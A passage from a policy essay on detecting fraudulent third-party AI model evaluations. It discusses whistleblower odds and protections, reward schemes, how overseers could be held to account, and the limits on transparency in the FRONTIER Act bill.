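The people who worked on a fraudulent evaluation are the most likely to know about it. An employee can report that the evaluator ran only 50 of the 500 tasks, or that a manager told staff to stop once the score looked low enough. The second would be hard to detect from the records alone. Someone at the developer might also notice that the access log doesn't match the report.

Suppose ten people know about a fraud, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With two people, it is about 10 percent. If an evaluator hands most of the testing to AI systems, fewer people see how it did the work, so fraud may be harder to catch.

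Employees will speak up more readily if the law protects them. The original draft of the Great American AI Act included whistleblower protections for employees and independent contractors who reported violations of federal law related to AI, according to DLA Piper. Covering contractors matters because a developer's staff, an evaluator's staff and a subcontractor may all work on the same test.

The FRONTIER Act bill has no such section. It would let members of the public confidentially report "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, but the list of these incidents does not include invented evaluations. An employee could still write to the Under Secretary about one, but would have no specific protection against dismissal.

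The US Securities and Exchange Commission can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The FRONTIER Act bill sets no fines for IVOs, so a similar programme for AI evaluators would need another source of money.

Tips can be wrong, and some come from rivals or people with a grudge. A reward makes false accusations more tempting. The overseer should treat a tip as a reason to inspect records or repeat a test, and should protect the informant's identity. In a firm of 15 people, anonymity may be impossible because the details of a complaint can reveal who wrote it. Protection against retaliation is therefore more important for evaluators than confidentiality.

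### Who checks the overseer

Strict rules achieve little if the overseer doesn't enforce them. The EPA had detailed rules on undercover cars but neglected its oversight of state inspection programmes, according to a 2018 report by its inspector general, who investigates the agency from within.

An overseer that never looks for false passes will report none, just like one whose evaluators are all honest, so its neglect is easy to miss. Overseers should therefore publish how many assessments they repeated, how many sets of records they examined and how many covert tests they ran, along with the results. They should also publish how long they took to act on evidence of fraud, which would have revealed the delay in Texas.

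The FRONTIER Act bill would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report to Congress every year on the market for IVOs, including their number, capacity and independence from the AI industry. The reports would not have to cover whether the Under Secretary enforces the rules, but Congress could add that requirement. The GAO could also test the licensing process as it tested Energy Star, by inventing an evaluator and applying for a licence. This would cost far less than a covert test with an AI model.

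State attorneys general could opt to receive the assessment reports and could ask for a review if they thought a developer had redacted too much. But the Under Secretary would carry out the review, so this would be a weak check on an overseer that wanted to hide its own failures.

Outsiders would have even less information. Developers would have to publish redacted assessment reports, but the bill exempts the material given to the Under Secretary from the federal Freedom of Information Act. The exemption protects trade secrets and dangerous technical details. It would also rule out the kind of request that let IPVM compare the public and private reports on Evolv's scanner.
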